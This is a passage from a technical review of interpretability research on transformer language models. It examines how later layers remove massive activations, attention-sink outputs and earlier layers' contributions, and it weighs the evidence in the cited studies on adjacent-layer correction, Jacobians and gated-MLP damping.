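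They also proposed looking for clean-up in other models and checking whether earlier studies had misread the high DLA values of some early heads. Their notebook lets others run the scan on a model of their choice. *Closed Gates Leak* uses a related test on sixteen larger models. It compares what an MLP writes along the preceding layer's contribution with and without that contribution in the MLP's input. The logic is the same as cutting the path from L0H2, but the test covers a whole layer's contribution and the layer immediately after it, whereas L0H2's output passes through all of layer 1 before attention heads remove it.

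### Massive activations: a second long-range case

In many large models, an early layer writes a few enormous values into the stream, and the last layers remove them. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. In Llama 2 7B, the largest such value is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a short text are massive. They always lie in the same two of the stream's 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

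These values appear abruptly. In Llama 2 7B they appear in the output of layer 2, counting from one, and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. In the 13B version they appear in layer 4. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces them to one specific layer in several model families, although other work has found models in which they emerge in two or more stages.

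Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, located the components that write and remove the spikes by examining the output of each attention block and each MLP separately. The table shows where these components are in seven models. All the locations come from that paper except that of the writer in Llama 3 8B, which Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, identified by switching it off.

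| Model | Layers | Written by | Removed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | MLP of layer 2 | MLP of layer 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | MLP of layer 4 | MLP of layer 39, attention of layer 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | MLP of layer 1 | MLP of layer 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | MLPs of layers 4 and 5 | MLP of layer 27, attention of layer 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | MLP of layer 5 | MLPs of layers 45 to 47, attention of layer 48 |
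| Qwen3 8B | 36 | MLP of layer 7 | MLPs of layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | MLP of layer 7 | Attention of layer 40 |

An MLP can produce such large values because each of its neurons multiplies two readings of the stream. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* shows that for the affected tokens in Llama 2 7B, the nonlinear function on one of these readings leaves it almost unchanged. Each coordinate of the output is then a quadratic function of the normalized input $h$. In the coordinates with spikes, a single input direction $s$ dominates this function:

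$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

where $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. Because of the square, a token whose input has nine times the projection onto $s$ produces an output 81 times as large. The coordinates with spikes share almost the same $s$ in this model, which explains why they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

Almost any token reaches this direction when it comes first. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary produce a spike in that position. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text, and the early blocks turn it towards $s$. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in many early heads, which has a similar effect.

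### What the spikes do between writing and removal

The middle layers receive a normalized copy of the stream, in which a spike shrinks nearly every other value at its token to almost zero. For example, if a token in Llama 2 7B has values of 2,622 and 1,547 in two coordinates and 0.2 in all the others, normalization turns these into about 55, 33 and 0.004 before the learned rescaling. All tokens with spikes therefore have nearly identical normalized vectors, and each attention head computes nearly the same key for them. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to any other, so these heads direct much of their attention to the token with the spike, which researchers call an attention sink.

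A head can attend to a sink when it has no useful information to move. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the head's output in this case as close to zero, because the values at the sink are small. Sun and colleagues found that the sink tokens in Llama 2 7B supply almost the same vector to every position, as a constant bias would.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the spike in Llama 3 8B by deleting the output of the first layer's MLP at the beginning-of-text token. This token's norm is normally at least a hundred times that of other tokens, but after the deletion it was at most twice theirs. The share of heads in the affected layers that use the token as a sink fell from 85–100% to zero. Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear. In Llama 2 7B this changed just four numbers, but average accuracy on five question-answering tests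 fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead set the four numbers to their averages over other texts, accuracy did not change. The model therefore depends on the spikes, even though they carry almost no information about the text.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that setting the spikes to zero does little or no harm in some models, including Falcon-2-11B. Standard models use spikes to create sinks, but models can also learn sinks without large spikes. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* compares several 7-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. In the ordinary model, the largest value was 3,818 and 46% of heads had a sink. Adding a second normalization after each block cut the largest value to 520, but 45% of heads still had a sink, and the model predicted text slightly better. When the training objective left out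 the early positions of each text, so that the model was trained only on long contexts, the largest value rose above 38,000 and the share of heads with a sink fell to 13%.

### How good the evidence for their removal is

The blocks that remove a spike write values of about the same size and the opposite sign in the same coordinates. Before that, the middle blocks typically add values to these coordinates that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike, so the cancellation is easy to see without averaging over many noisy vectors. Some models do not follow this pattern. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reports that the largest values occur at the last layer in Gemma-7B and increase in several steps through the middle of the network in Falcon-2-11B.

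It is less certain that the late blocks erase the spikes by reading them and writing their negative. The interventions on the spikes tested what happens when an early MLP does not write them, or when their values change. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* bases its claim of removal on the size and sign of the late blocks' outputs, and did not switch those blocks off. It also did not delete the spike from a late block's input alone, which would be the equivalent of cutting the path from L0H2.

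There is good indirect evidence that these blocks respond to the spike. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP that writes the spike and the MLP that removes it share a high-gain quadratic form that no other MLP in the model has. The removing MLP produces an extreme output only at tokens that have a spike, where normalization has made everything else in its input tiny. It would have to be extraordinarily sensitive to one of those tiny components to be responding to something other than the spike.

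Research on why spikes persist through the middle layers complicates this argument. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) examined three Llama-style models and one Qwen3 model, with 135 million to 2.6 billion parameters. They found that most of the matrices that attention heads and MLPs use to read the stream give unusually little weight to the coordinates with spikes, while the matrices that write to the stream are not restricted in this way. They call this weak reading read-blindness and argue that spikes persist because a layer cannot correct a value it hardly reads. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the layers even tend to push the values at these coordinates slightly further in the direction they already have.

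"Blindness" is a strong word for what Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured, and they describe it as partial. Their score is 0.5 if a matrix gives a coordinate average weight and 1 if it gives it no weight. For the value matrices of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the typical score is 0.75, even when each coordinate's score is taken from the layer where it is highest. By their formula, a coordinate with that score still gets a third of the average squared weight, so much of a very large value could get through. The key matrices suppress the coordinates less than the other matrices do, which fits the role of spikes in attracting attention.

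They also trained versions of this model in which certain matrices could not become unresponsive to the spikes. Fixing the value matrices reduced the largest activation only from about 2,270 to 2,080. Fixing the input matrices of the MLPs reduced it to 681, perhaps partly because those matrices could no longer learn. In each version, the spikes still appeared and the other read matrices still did not respond to them.

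Read-blindness explains why the spikes last through the middle of the network, but it makes their removal at the end harder to understand. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that an MLP can write a large value to a coordinate without reading that coordinate, because the input direction $s$ that triggers the write can lie elsewhere. This is how an early MLP creates a spike where none exists yet. A late MLP that worked the same way would respond to some other feature of the token and subtract the spike's value without reading it, which would not be erasure. Deleting the spike from the late block's input, while keeping the scale of the rest of the input, would test whether this happens. If it does, the block would still write the opposite value and create a spike of the opposite sign.

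Whichever explanation is right, direct readout can give the same kind of false positive for spikes as for L0H2. DLA assigns large and almost opposite effects to the early and late MLPs at the first token, unless the unembedding puts no weight on the affected coordinates.

L0H2's output and the massive activations also seem to change little from text to text, which may be why later layers can remove them so thoroughly. L0H2 appears to write much the same vector at a given position in every text, and the largest activation in Llama 2 7B varies by only about 6%. A later component can therefore learn during training roughly what to subtract. A fact or a guess about the next word changes with the text, so a later component would have to read what the earlier layer had written before subtracting it.

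## Adjacent layers that reverse each other

L0H2's output and the massive activations stay in the stream for some time before other components remove them. Patrawala and colleagues found a more immediate opposition, in which a layer writes against part of what the previous layer wrote. They named it the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism (TLCM), or more plainly, adjacent-layer correction. It occurs on nearly every token of ordinary text, so it resembles the routine deletion that Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021.

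### Cosines between every pair of layers

Patrawala and colleagues ran their pairwise comparison on seven families of open models, using documents from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to oppose each other, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. The average cosine between neighbours was typically between −0.3 and −0.15, and as low as −0.4. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. Layers further apart were mostly at right angles or positively correlated.

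This is weak evidence that late layers cancel early ones. If layer 25 routinely removed what layer 5 wrote, their cosine would be negative too. The timing also doesn't fit well with the idea that layers delete content to free up space. As Patrawala and colleagues point out, a model that deletes content it no longer needs could let several layers use it first, but here only one layer reads it before the reversal.

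This measurement could still miss long-range removal. The erasure of L0H2's output would hardly change the cosine between whole layers, because L0H2 is only one of eight heads in a layer that also has an MLP. Small effects could also add up. If 25 later layers each wrote a vector as long as an early contribution and had a cosine of −0.01 with it, together they would remove a quarter of that contribution. Each cosine would still look like zero on the published colour scale, which runs from −0.2 to 0.2.

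The average effect is also weaker than the published figure of about −0.2. When *Closed Gates Leak* reran the released code on Llama 3.1 8B, the 16 adjacent pairs in the range of layers where the effect is strongest had a mean cosine of −0.133, and the strongest pair reached −0.229. The mean over all adjacent pairs was −0.034, because many pairs outside that range do not oppose each other. The effect also varies widely between models. Over a comparable range of layers, the mean was −0.18 in Llama-3.2-1B but only −0.03 in Mistral-7B, even though Mistral is one of the five families said to show the effect.

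Whether adjacent layers in Phi-3-mini appear to reverse each other depends on how one treats the directions that all tokens share. The mean cosine was +0.08, but it was −0.05 after *Closed Gates Leak* set the five largest coordinates to zero and subtracted each layer's average contribution. Patrawala and colleagues had suggested that Phi and GPT-2 lack this reversal because both use dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Phi-3-mini may not need that explanation, since its adjusted cosine is negative.

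### When the effect appears

Patrawala and colleagues examined seven training checkpoints of each of three OLMo models. In OLMo 7B, they found no consistent opposition 5% of the way through training. It appeared in the middle layers by 21%, or about half a trillion tokens, then strengthened and spread to more layers. The model learns it during pretraining, before any instruction tuning, but it could be a side effect of training rather than something useful.

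Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 requests for essays, memos and similar texts, generating 79,000 tokens. Each token's count is the number of adjacent layer pairs, out of 31, with a cosine below −0.1. Newlines averaged 12.41 and "sustainability" averaged 7.63. Numbers, dates, brackets and punctuation generally had high counts, while ordinary content words had low ones.

The abstract of the 2025 conference version says that the mechanism operates most strongly on "punctuation and numbers". The 2026 version refers to tokens with high contextual dependency, meaning that their interpretation depends on the surrounding text. The later description is plausible, but Patrawala and colleagues did not measure the dependency of each token separately. Some of the counts also rest on less evidence than they seem to. "Jul" and "Today" each occur exactly 100 times with a standard error of zero, probably because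 they belong to a fixed header at the start of every conversation, in which case the 100 identical copies amount to a single observation. The highest count, 16.66, belongs to "202", which in Llama's tokenizer is the first part of years such as 2024, so the same header may supply most of its 265 occurrences.

In 2,000 long WikiText documents, tokens with more text before them had more corrections, about one extra pair of layers per 1,000 tokens. The strength of the effect changes less than this count suggests. In *Closed Gates Leak*, the mean cosine in Llama 3.1 8B moved only from −0.133 in the first 192 positions to −0.141 beyond position 1,024. A small shift like this can raise the count by pushing many values across a threshold.

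### Attention and MLPs

Attention outputs in different layers are positively correlated with each other. The opposition comes mainly from the MLPs, whose outputs oppose those of the preceding layer's MLP and of earlier attention layers. Attention outputs also oppose the preceding MLP's output. Patrawala and colleagues conclude that MLPs do most of the correction, but that attention must be involved because the effect depends on context. The inference about attention is weak, because an MLP can respond to context that attention heads in earlier layers have already brought to its position.

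### Scaling the previous layer's contribution

To test whether a layer responds directly to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues took a layer's contribution $a$ and changed its size in the input of the next layer. If $x$ is the normal input, which already contains $a$, the next layer instead received

$$x + \alpha a, \qquad -1 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At $\alpha = -1$ the contribution is absent, at 0 it has its normal size, and at 1 it is doubled. The cosine between $a$ and what the next layer wrote fell almost linearly as $\alpha$ rose, for five random tokens in each layer examined. At $\alpha = -1$ the cosine was often positive, especially in earlier layers, which means the next layer wrote partly in the direction of the missing vector.

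The next layer therefore responds to its predecessor's output, so a shared response to older content cannot be the whole explanation. By the standard applied to L0H2, this is partial erasure. But the experiment has no control vector, and a layer that shrinks everything it reads would produce the same falling line. The test therefore does not show that the layer specifically erases what its predecessor wrote.

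*Closed Gates Leak* separates the response from whatever the next layer would have written anyway. Let $v$ be the previous layer's contribution. The fraction of $v$ that the next layer adds, which is the projection ratio of its contribution onto $v$, equals

$$A + C - D$$

$A$ is what the next layer's attention writes along $v$, and $C$ is what its MLP writes along $v$ when $v$ is missing from the MLP's input. The damping, $D$, is how much less the MLP writes along $v$ when $v$ is present. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, $A + C$ is 0.141 and $D$ is 0.276. The next layer therefore writes another 14% of $v$ whether or not $v$ is in the MLP's input, and the MLP's response to $v$ removes 28%, for a net removal of 13.5%.

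The table gives these values for ten models, averaged over the same middle range of layers. The last four columns use contributions with the shared directions removed. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Model | Raw cosine | Adjusted cosine | $A + C$ | $D$ | Net fraction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.181 | −0.222 | 0.253 | 0.497 | −0.244 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.172 | −0.184 | 0.148 | 0.336 | −0.189 |
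| OLMo-1B | −0.168 | −0.170 | 0.143 | 0.318 | −0.175 |
| Pythia-160m | −0.105 | −0.155 | 0.196 | 0.361 | −0.165 |
| Gemma-2B | −0.015 | −0.145 | 0.128 | 0.273 | −0.145 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −0.118 | −0.127 | 0.141 | 0.276 | −0.135 |
| Phi-3-mini | +0.083 | −0.052 | 0.100 | 0.148 | −0.048 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.026 | −0.035 | 0.141 | 0.177 | −0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | +0.063 | +0.031 | 0.195 | 0.118 | +0.076 |
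| GPT-2 | +0.220 | +0.148 | 0.319 | 0.141 | +0.178 |

GPT-2's MLPs also damp their input, but its layers write so much in the same direction that adjacent layers still reinforce each other on balance. Over the training of OLMo-1B, $C$ stays between 0.12 and 0.18 while $D$ rises from almost zero to 0.30, and cancellation begins when $D$ exceeds the rest.

The decomposition also explains why only adjacent layers seem to reverse each other, even though later layers keep damping older content. Two layers after a vector enters the stream, an MLP still damps each unit of it 90–95% as strongly as the first MLP did. But the layer in between has already removed some of the vector, and attention now writes in the same direction as the vector, so the average cosine is between −0.06 and +0.06.

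### The Jacobian of a single layer

Patrawala and colleagues next asked whether the correction shrinks the previous contribution evenly or targets parts of it. They used the layer's Jacobian $J$, the matrix of partial derivatives of what the layer writes with respect to its input. A small change $\Delta$ in the input changes the layer's contribution by about $J\Delta$, so the stream after the layer changes by $\Delta + J\Delta$. They symmetrized this matrix,

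$$\bar J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(J + J^{\top})$$

which gives it real eigenvalues and eigenvectors at right angles to each other. On their reading, the layer removes an eigenvector with eigenvalue −1, leaves one with eigenvalue 0 alone, and strengthens one with eigenvalue 0.5 by half.

Patrawala and colleagues split the previous layer's contribution into components along these eigenvectors and kept the 50 largest, which account for a little over 15% of its variance. They compared 50 cases where adjacent layers opposed each other with 50 where they did not. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and 0.5 in the opposing cases and had a single peak at 0 in the others. They conclude that the next layer fully reverses some directions and reinforces others, which uniform shrinkage could not produce.

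About 3,000 of the full matrix's 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. The 2025 abstract nevertheless says that the mechanism "actively corrects a small subspace". The 2026 version describes the reinforced part as the smaller one, which fits the count better. The 50 chosen directions may also not be typical, since almost 85% of the contribution's variance lies outside them. *Closed Gates Leak* repeated the analysis on the same model and text and measured the response along the entire contribution. The next layer offset about 34% of a small change in that contribution.

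### What an eigenvalue of −1 leaves behind

In their Appendix B, Patrawala and colleagues prove that $\bar J$ correctly predicts whether the layer's response to a small change points with or against that change. The proof uses the identity

$$\Delta^{\top} J \Delta = \Delta^{\top} \bar J \Delta$$

For a unit eigenvector $e$ of $\bar J$ with eigenvalue −1, the layer therefore does remove the component along $e$, to first order. But the main text goes further and says that nothing of the change remains in the stream. That would follow if $e$ were an eigenvector of $J$ itself. In general,

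$$J e = \lambda e + K e, \qquad K = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(J - J^{\top})$$

and $Ke$ is always at right angles to $e$. Symmetrizing discards $K$, and with it everything that the layer writes in other directions in response to $e$.

A layer with two dimensions shows how much this can hide. Suppose

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This layer re-encodes information, even though both eigenvalues of $\bar J$ are −1, as they would be for complete removal. If the input changes by (1, 0), the layer adds (−1, 2), so the change in the stream becomes (0, 2). The first coordinate no longer changes, but the second now holds the same information at twice the size, and a later layer could easily read it.

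How often this happens depends on how large $K$ is in real models. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed full Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. One measure is the overlap between the 64 directions a layer responds to most strongly and the 64 directions in which it writes its strongest responses. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama, it rises from about 0.04 in early layers to 0.70 near the end if the Jacobian includes the part of the stream that passes through unchanged. For the layer's own computation, which corresponds to $J$ above, it stays below roughly 0.2 throughout. Layers therefore write much of their response in directions other than those they read, and an eigenvalue near −1 probably often comes with a substantial write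 in other directions.

Fernando and Guitchounts describe the early layers as dominated by rotation, and even as nearly pure rotators. That is too strong, because a rotation preserves lengths, whereas these layers stretch some directions about a million times more than others. They also emphasize that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which signal rotation, but a random real matrix of this size would have only about 51 real eigenvalues, so almost 99% would be complex. They computed the eigenvalues and alignment scores from Jacobians averaged over samples, and they ran each token without its context, so each token could attend only to itself.

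Their results still weaken the claim of full reversal, but they do not show that the specific content an earlier layer wrote survives in a new direction. Measuring the length of $Ke$ for the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near −1 would show how much the layer writes in other directions. Testing whether a decoder can recover the "removed" content one layer later would show whether that write preserves it.

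### The propose-and-reject hypothesis

Patrawala and colleagues offer the propose-and-reject hypothesis to organize their results. Under this hypothesis, one layer writes several candidate features, and the next layer uses its attention heads to gather context and removes the candidates that do not fit. In their example, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the final token, "202", of "1,808,202", and the next might keep only "million".

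They state that they did not test this hypothesis. No experiment identified the features a layer proposed or checked whether the rejected ones were wrong. They argue that the hypothesis fits the role of both attention and MLPs, the increase with context, the concentration in the first two thirds of the layers, the restriction to neighbours, and the selective Jacobian. However, damping continues for older content, which undermines the restriction to neighbours, and the point about the Jacobian depends on whether the layer really selects.

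*Closed Gates Leak* tested whether the next layer selectively removes unsuitable contributions. It compared what the previous layer wrote at each token with what that layer wrote at another token of the same document. If the removal were selective, one might expect the next layer to respond more strongly to the token's own vector. In all ten models with gated MLPs, the MLP instead damped the token's own vector slightly less, 88–99% as strongly as the other token's. In nine of the ten, the damping of the token's own vector was also within 9% of the damping of a random direction, once the shared directions were removed.

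The two clusters of eigenvalues also did not depend on using the right token. Among the 50 strongest directions of a token's own previous contribution, 37% had eigenvalues below −0.75 and 29% had eigenvalues above +0.25, compared with 41% and 16% for the other token's contribution. The two clusters therefore don't prove that a layer selects among the proposals for a particular token. But the share of reinforced directions is almost twice as high for the token's own contribution, so the layer may still select in a weaker way, by shrinking most of the contribution and keeping or strengthening the parts that fit.

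These comparisons concern whole contributions, so a layer that removed "thousand" and kept "million" could have the same average response as one that shrank both a little. *Closed Gates Leak* notes that ruling out this kind of selective removal would require a dictionary of individual features. The propose-and-reject hypothesis could still be true of some features, but Patrawala and colleagues' evidence for it would look much the same if it were false.

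### Closed gates as a rival explanation

*Closed Gates Leak* traces the damping to the activation functions in gated MLPs. Each neuron in such an MLP adds

$$\phi(g \cdot z)\,(u \cdot z)\,d$$

to the stream, where $z$ is the normalized input, $g$ the gate direction, $u$ the linear input direction and $d$ the output direction. The most common choice for $\phi$ is SiLU, $\phi(t) = t/(1 + e^{-t})$. One might expect a neuron with a negative gate reading to be switched off, but SiLU is slightly negative there, with a minimum of −0.28.

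A neuron whose output direction $d$ is the same as its input direction $u$ can strengthen or weaken what it reads. With a gate reading of 2 and a linear input of 3, it writes about $5.3\,d$, which strengthens the input. If the gate reading falls to −1, it writes about $-0.8\,d$ for a linear input of 3 and $+0.8\,d$ for −3, pulling the stream towards zero along $u$ in both cases. In the middle layers of the ten models, 62–83% of gates are closed at any token, and 53–91% of neurons have input and output directions that at least roughly agree. Their small subtractions add up, and an MLP shrinks an average direction by 15–46%. The effect varies widely between directions, and a fifth to a third of them grow.

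Gerstner and Schütze compared neurons' weights and found that input and output directions mostly agree in the early-middle layers. But such neurons reinforce what they read only while their gates are open, and they oppose it the rest of the time, which is most of the time. Gerstner and Schütze described this reversal for single neurons. *Closed Gates Leak* adds that the reversal, summed over neurons, accounts for most or all of the damping of the previous contribution in every gated model tested.

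The strongest support comes from an intervention during training. *Closed Gates Leak* continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 249 million tokens while gradually setting the negative part of the activation function to zero. The cosine between neighbouring layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021, but stayed at −0.170 in a control run with the usual activation function. Three repetitions gave very similar results. In Llama-3.2-1B, a single run raised the cosine from −0.222 to +0.148, compared with −0.181 in the control. Similarly, two published versions of Llama-2-7B that replace SiLU with ReLU, which is exactly zero for negative inputs, have about a tenth of the original's average damping, although they also differ from it in other aspects of their training.

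Closed gates don't fully explain the cancellation, because Pythia-160m has no gates but cancels about as strongly as OLMo-1B. Its damping comes from active neurons whose output directions oppose their input directions, and OLMo-1B also began to cancel this way early in training. That different architectures produce a similar contraction in different ways suggests that it may serve some purpose, perhaps noise reduction. If features overlap, each one leaves small traces along many others. A layer that shrinks weak readings while open gates strengthen relevant ones would suppress those traces. This would resemble propose-and-reject, but the next layer would not need to detect what the previous one had added.

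Removing the contraction hurt performance, but this does not settle whether the contraction is useful. The altered Qwen model had a loss of 2.888, compared with 2.723 for the control, and the gap was about twice as large for Llama. Either the contraction helps, or a network trained with it needs more time to adapt to its removal. Small models of 51 million parameters trained from scratch did equally well with the negative part (a loss of 3.441) and without it (3.439), but neither kind developed cancellation.

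### Normalization and mixtures of experts

Patrawala and colleagues consider another architectural cause: layers might write too much to the residual stream, and the next layer might then remove some of it. This could happen because each layer reads a normalized copy of the stream, which doesn't show how large the layer's output must be to make a difference. They reject this as the full explanation because the correction is only partial and because it persists under other normalization schemes. Gemma 2 also normalizes each block's output, which should make the size of the stream more predictable, yet the effect is stronger there than in the first Gemma models. OLMo 2 normalizes only the outputs of its blocks, and the effect is still strong.

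The rival account also does not cover these two designs, because *Closed Gates Leak* did not decompose the damping in any model that normalizes its MLP's output.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small MLPs, may lack this reversal. *Closed Gates Leak* tested two and found that neighbouring layers reinforce each other slightly in OLMoE-1B-7B (cosine +0.03) and more in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (+0.19). OLMoE's layers still damp the previous layer's contribution, but what they write in the same direction outweighs the damping. gpt-oss-20b showed no damping. Two models are too few to show that the use of experts is the reason.

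### Claimed consequences for sparse autoencoders and steering

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that adjacent-layer correction explains several difficulties in interpreting and controlling models. One concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that express an internal vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. An SAE trained at a single layer cannot distinguish content that will last from content that the next layer will reverse. Patrawala and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding that a language model judged more than half of an SAE's active features irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text.

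The connection is speculative. At any point in the stream, the latest layer's contribution is the only one the next layer has not yet acted on, so the short-lived proposals should be a small part of the total, although they could include many weak features. Poor labels or an imperfect dictionary would be simpler explanations. The hypothesis can be tested, since it predicts that the next layer should oppose irrelevant features more than relevant ones. If MLPs shrink most of what they read, that difference may be small or absent.

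They also argue that transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, do better than SAEs because transcoders can represent a correction as a response to that input.

The argument about steering is somewhat stronger. Researchers steer a model by adding a feature's direction to the stream. In earlier work, they needed to add up to ten times the feature's normal maximum to get a strong effect. Patrawala and colleagues propose that the added vector must overcome the next layer's correction, which starts to weaken when the previous layer's contribution is scaled to several times its normal size. A single layer's response is too small to explain a factor of ten, because if it removes 34% of the added vector, making the vector about 1.5 times as large would compensate.

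Repeated damping could have a much larger effect. If each of ten layers removed 20% of an added direction, only 11% would remain, and compensating for that would take a vector about nine times as large. This estimate is rough because layers amplify some directions and may carry the information forward in others. It would also apply to any direction that MLPs shrink, whether or not the shrinking is a specific response to the added vector. Patrawala and colleagues suggest using the Jacobian to find directions that the next layer does not oppose, then steering along those. They have not tried this, and an eigenvalue near zero at one layer would not guarantee that later layers preserve the vector.

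## Where in the network removal and reinforcement occur

Neighbouring layers oppose each other mostly in the first two thirds of the network. Studies that make other comparisons appear to disagree about where removal happens. In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in much of the first half write against the residual stream, and those in the second half write along it. The weights of single neurons suggest the reverse order, with reinforcement in the early-middle layers and removal near the end. Research on how neurons affect output tokens also finds suppression in the last layers.

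### What layers write compared with the whole stream

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths word problems from GSM8K. For each layer, they averaged the cosine similarity between what the layer adds and the stream it receives. The average is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It changes sharply to positive around the middle. The other Llama and Qwen models they tested show a similar pattern.

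Csordás and colleagues interpret these signs as showing that a layer erases or strengthens features. They state two limits: the cosine does not capture new features that the layer writes at the same time, and the interpretation may not fully hold in practice if models store features in superposition.

A layer can also score as reinforcing without strengthening anything specific to the text, if it adds to directions that the residual stream shares across texts.

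Adjacent-layer correction could account for part of the negative phase, but probably only a small part. Suppose the previous layer's contribution is 0.3 times as long as the stream. If the next layer's contribution has a cosine of −0.2 with it and is at right angles to the rest of the stream, its cosine with the whole stream is only −0.06. Opposition between neighbours can also continue past the middle of the network, where the cosine with the stream is already positive, because a layer can write against its predecessor's contribution while writing along the much larger remainder.

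The sign changes at about the depth where the layers' outputs become small relative to the stream. This drop is largest for attention. Each late layer therefore reinforces the stream only slightly. For example, an update with a relative norm of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.2 adds 2% to the stream along its existing direction, and forty such layers would roughly double it.

### What happens when a layer is missing

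Csordás and colleagues also skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer wrote. If $c_\ell$ is a later layer's normal contribution and $\bar c_\ell$ its contribution after the skip, the change is

$$\frac{\|c_\ell - \bar c_\ell\|}{\|c_\ell\|}$$

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly changed the contributions of later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. The measure was the largest change over all tokens and prompts. Late layers still affected the model's output probabilities about as much as early ones did, so they seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of each other.

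This result limits how much late layers can erase one another's output. A layer must respond to another's output to erase it, and because the measure takes the maximum, a low value means that even the strongest response was weak. The result does not rule out late layers removing content from the first half. The measure records the size of a response but not its direction, so it cannot distinguish a layer that uses early content from one that erases it.

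In another version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a randomly chosen token and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on them, except for a few layers at the very top. The logit lens gives similar evidence, since its predictions begin to approach the model's final ones at about the depth where the cosine changes sign. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token rather than computing results for later tokens to use. Qwen 3 32B is an exception in the first half because its early layers hardly build on each other's results from previous tokens. Around layer 40, the model begins to combine these results, and a single layer moves most of the information.

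Replacing the stream at a token with an average over other texts tests how long the model needs the content there. In arithmetic problems, this replacement changed the answer when made before the middle of the network and had little effect afterwards. This timing fits poorly with the simplest version of the 2021 deletion conjecture, in which layers mainly delete content after its last use. Removal should then be greater after the middle, but the layers oppose the stream on balance earlier, while the model still needs what it holds. The average cosine does not identify the content they oppose, so the early layers might still be deleting intermediate results that have already been used.

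### Neurons that enrich or deplete what they detect

Gerstner and Schütze classify each neuron by its weights. Their main measure is $\cos(u,d)$, the cosine between the linear input direction $u$ and the output direction $d$. They combine it with the cosine between the gate direction $g$ and $d$, ignoring the sign of the latter cosine because reversing both $u$ and $d$ flips it without changing the neuron's behaviour. With a threshold of 0.5, this gives six classes.

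| Class | $\cos(u,d)$ | Size of $\cos(g,d)$ | Effect while the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Adds to the direction that both readings detect |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Adds to the linear input's direction if the gate detects something else |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | Subtracts from the direction that both readings detect |
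| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | Subtracts from the linear input's direction if the gate detects something else |
| Proportional change | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Adds or subtracts the gate's direction, depending on the linear input |
| Orthogonal output | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Writes mostly in a direction that neither reading detects |

In Llama-3.2-3B, which Gerstner and Schütze consider representative of the 12 models, three quarters of the neurons have orthogonal output. The other five classes make up the remaining quarter, and as much as half of the neurons in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of the neurons in these five classes are conditional enrichment neurons, which dominate the early-middle layers of every model.

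The other four classes therefore contain less than 5% of neurons in total, so strong depletion is rare in this model. The shift towards removal appears mainly in the median of $\cos(u,d)$ and in a separate cluster of depletion-like neurons in the last three layers. Some models, including OLMo, also have a cluster of conditional depletion neurons in their middle or later layers.

Enrichment adds other content as well as amplifying $u$. At a cosine of 0.5, an output vector of length 1 has a component of 0.5 along $u$ and 0.87 at right angles to it. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that such a neuron adds related information. For example, a neuron that detects "Ireland" might write something closer to "Dublin". They link the early-middle neurons to adding related information and the late depletion neurons to removing attributes that the prediction does not need, but they have not tested either link.

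One of their examples from OLMo-7B shows that the weights alone do not determine what a neuron does. A depletion neuron in the last layer has an output direction opposed to "again". It often fires strongly at punctuation where the text continues with "meanwhile" or "instead", so it may keep the model from predicting the similar word "again". But after "once", where "again" is plausible, the gate reading is slightly negative, which reverses the neuron's effect and strengthens "again".

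### Suppression of tokens in the last layers

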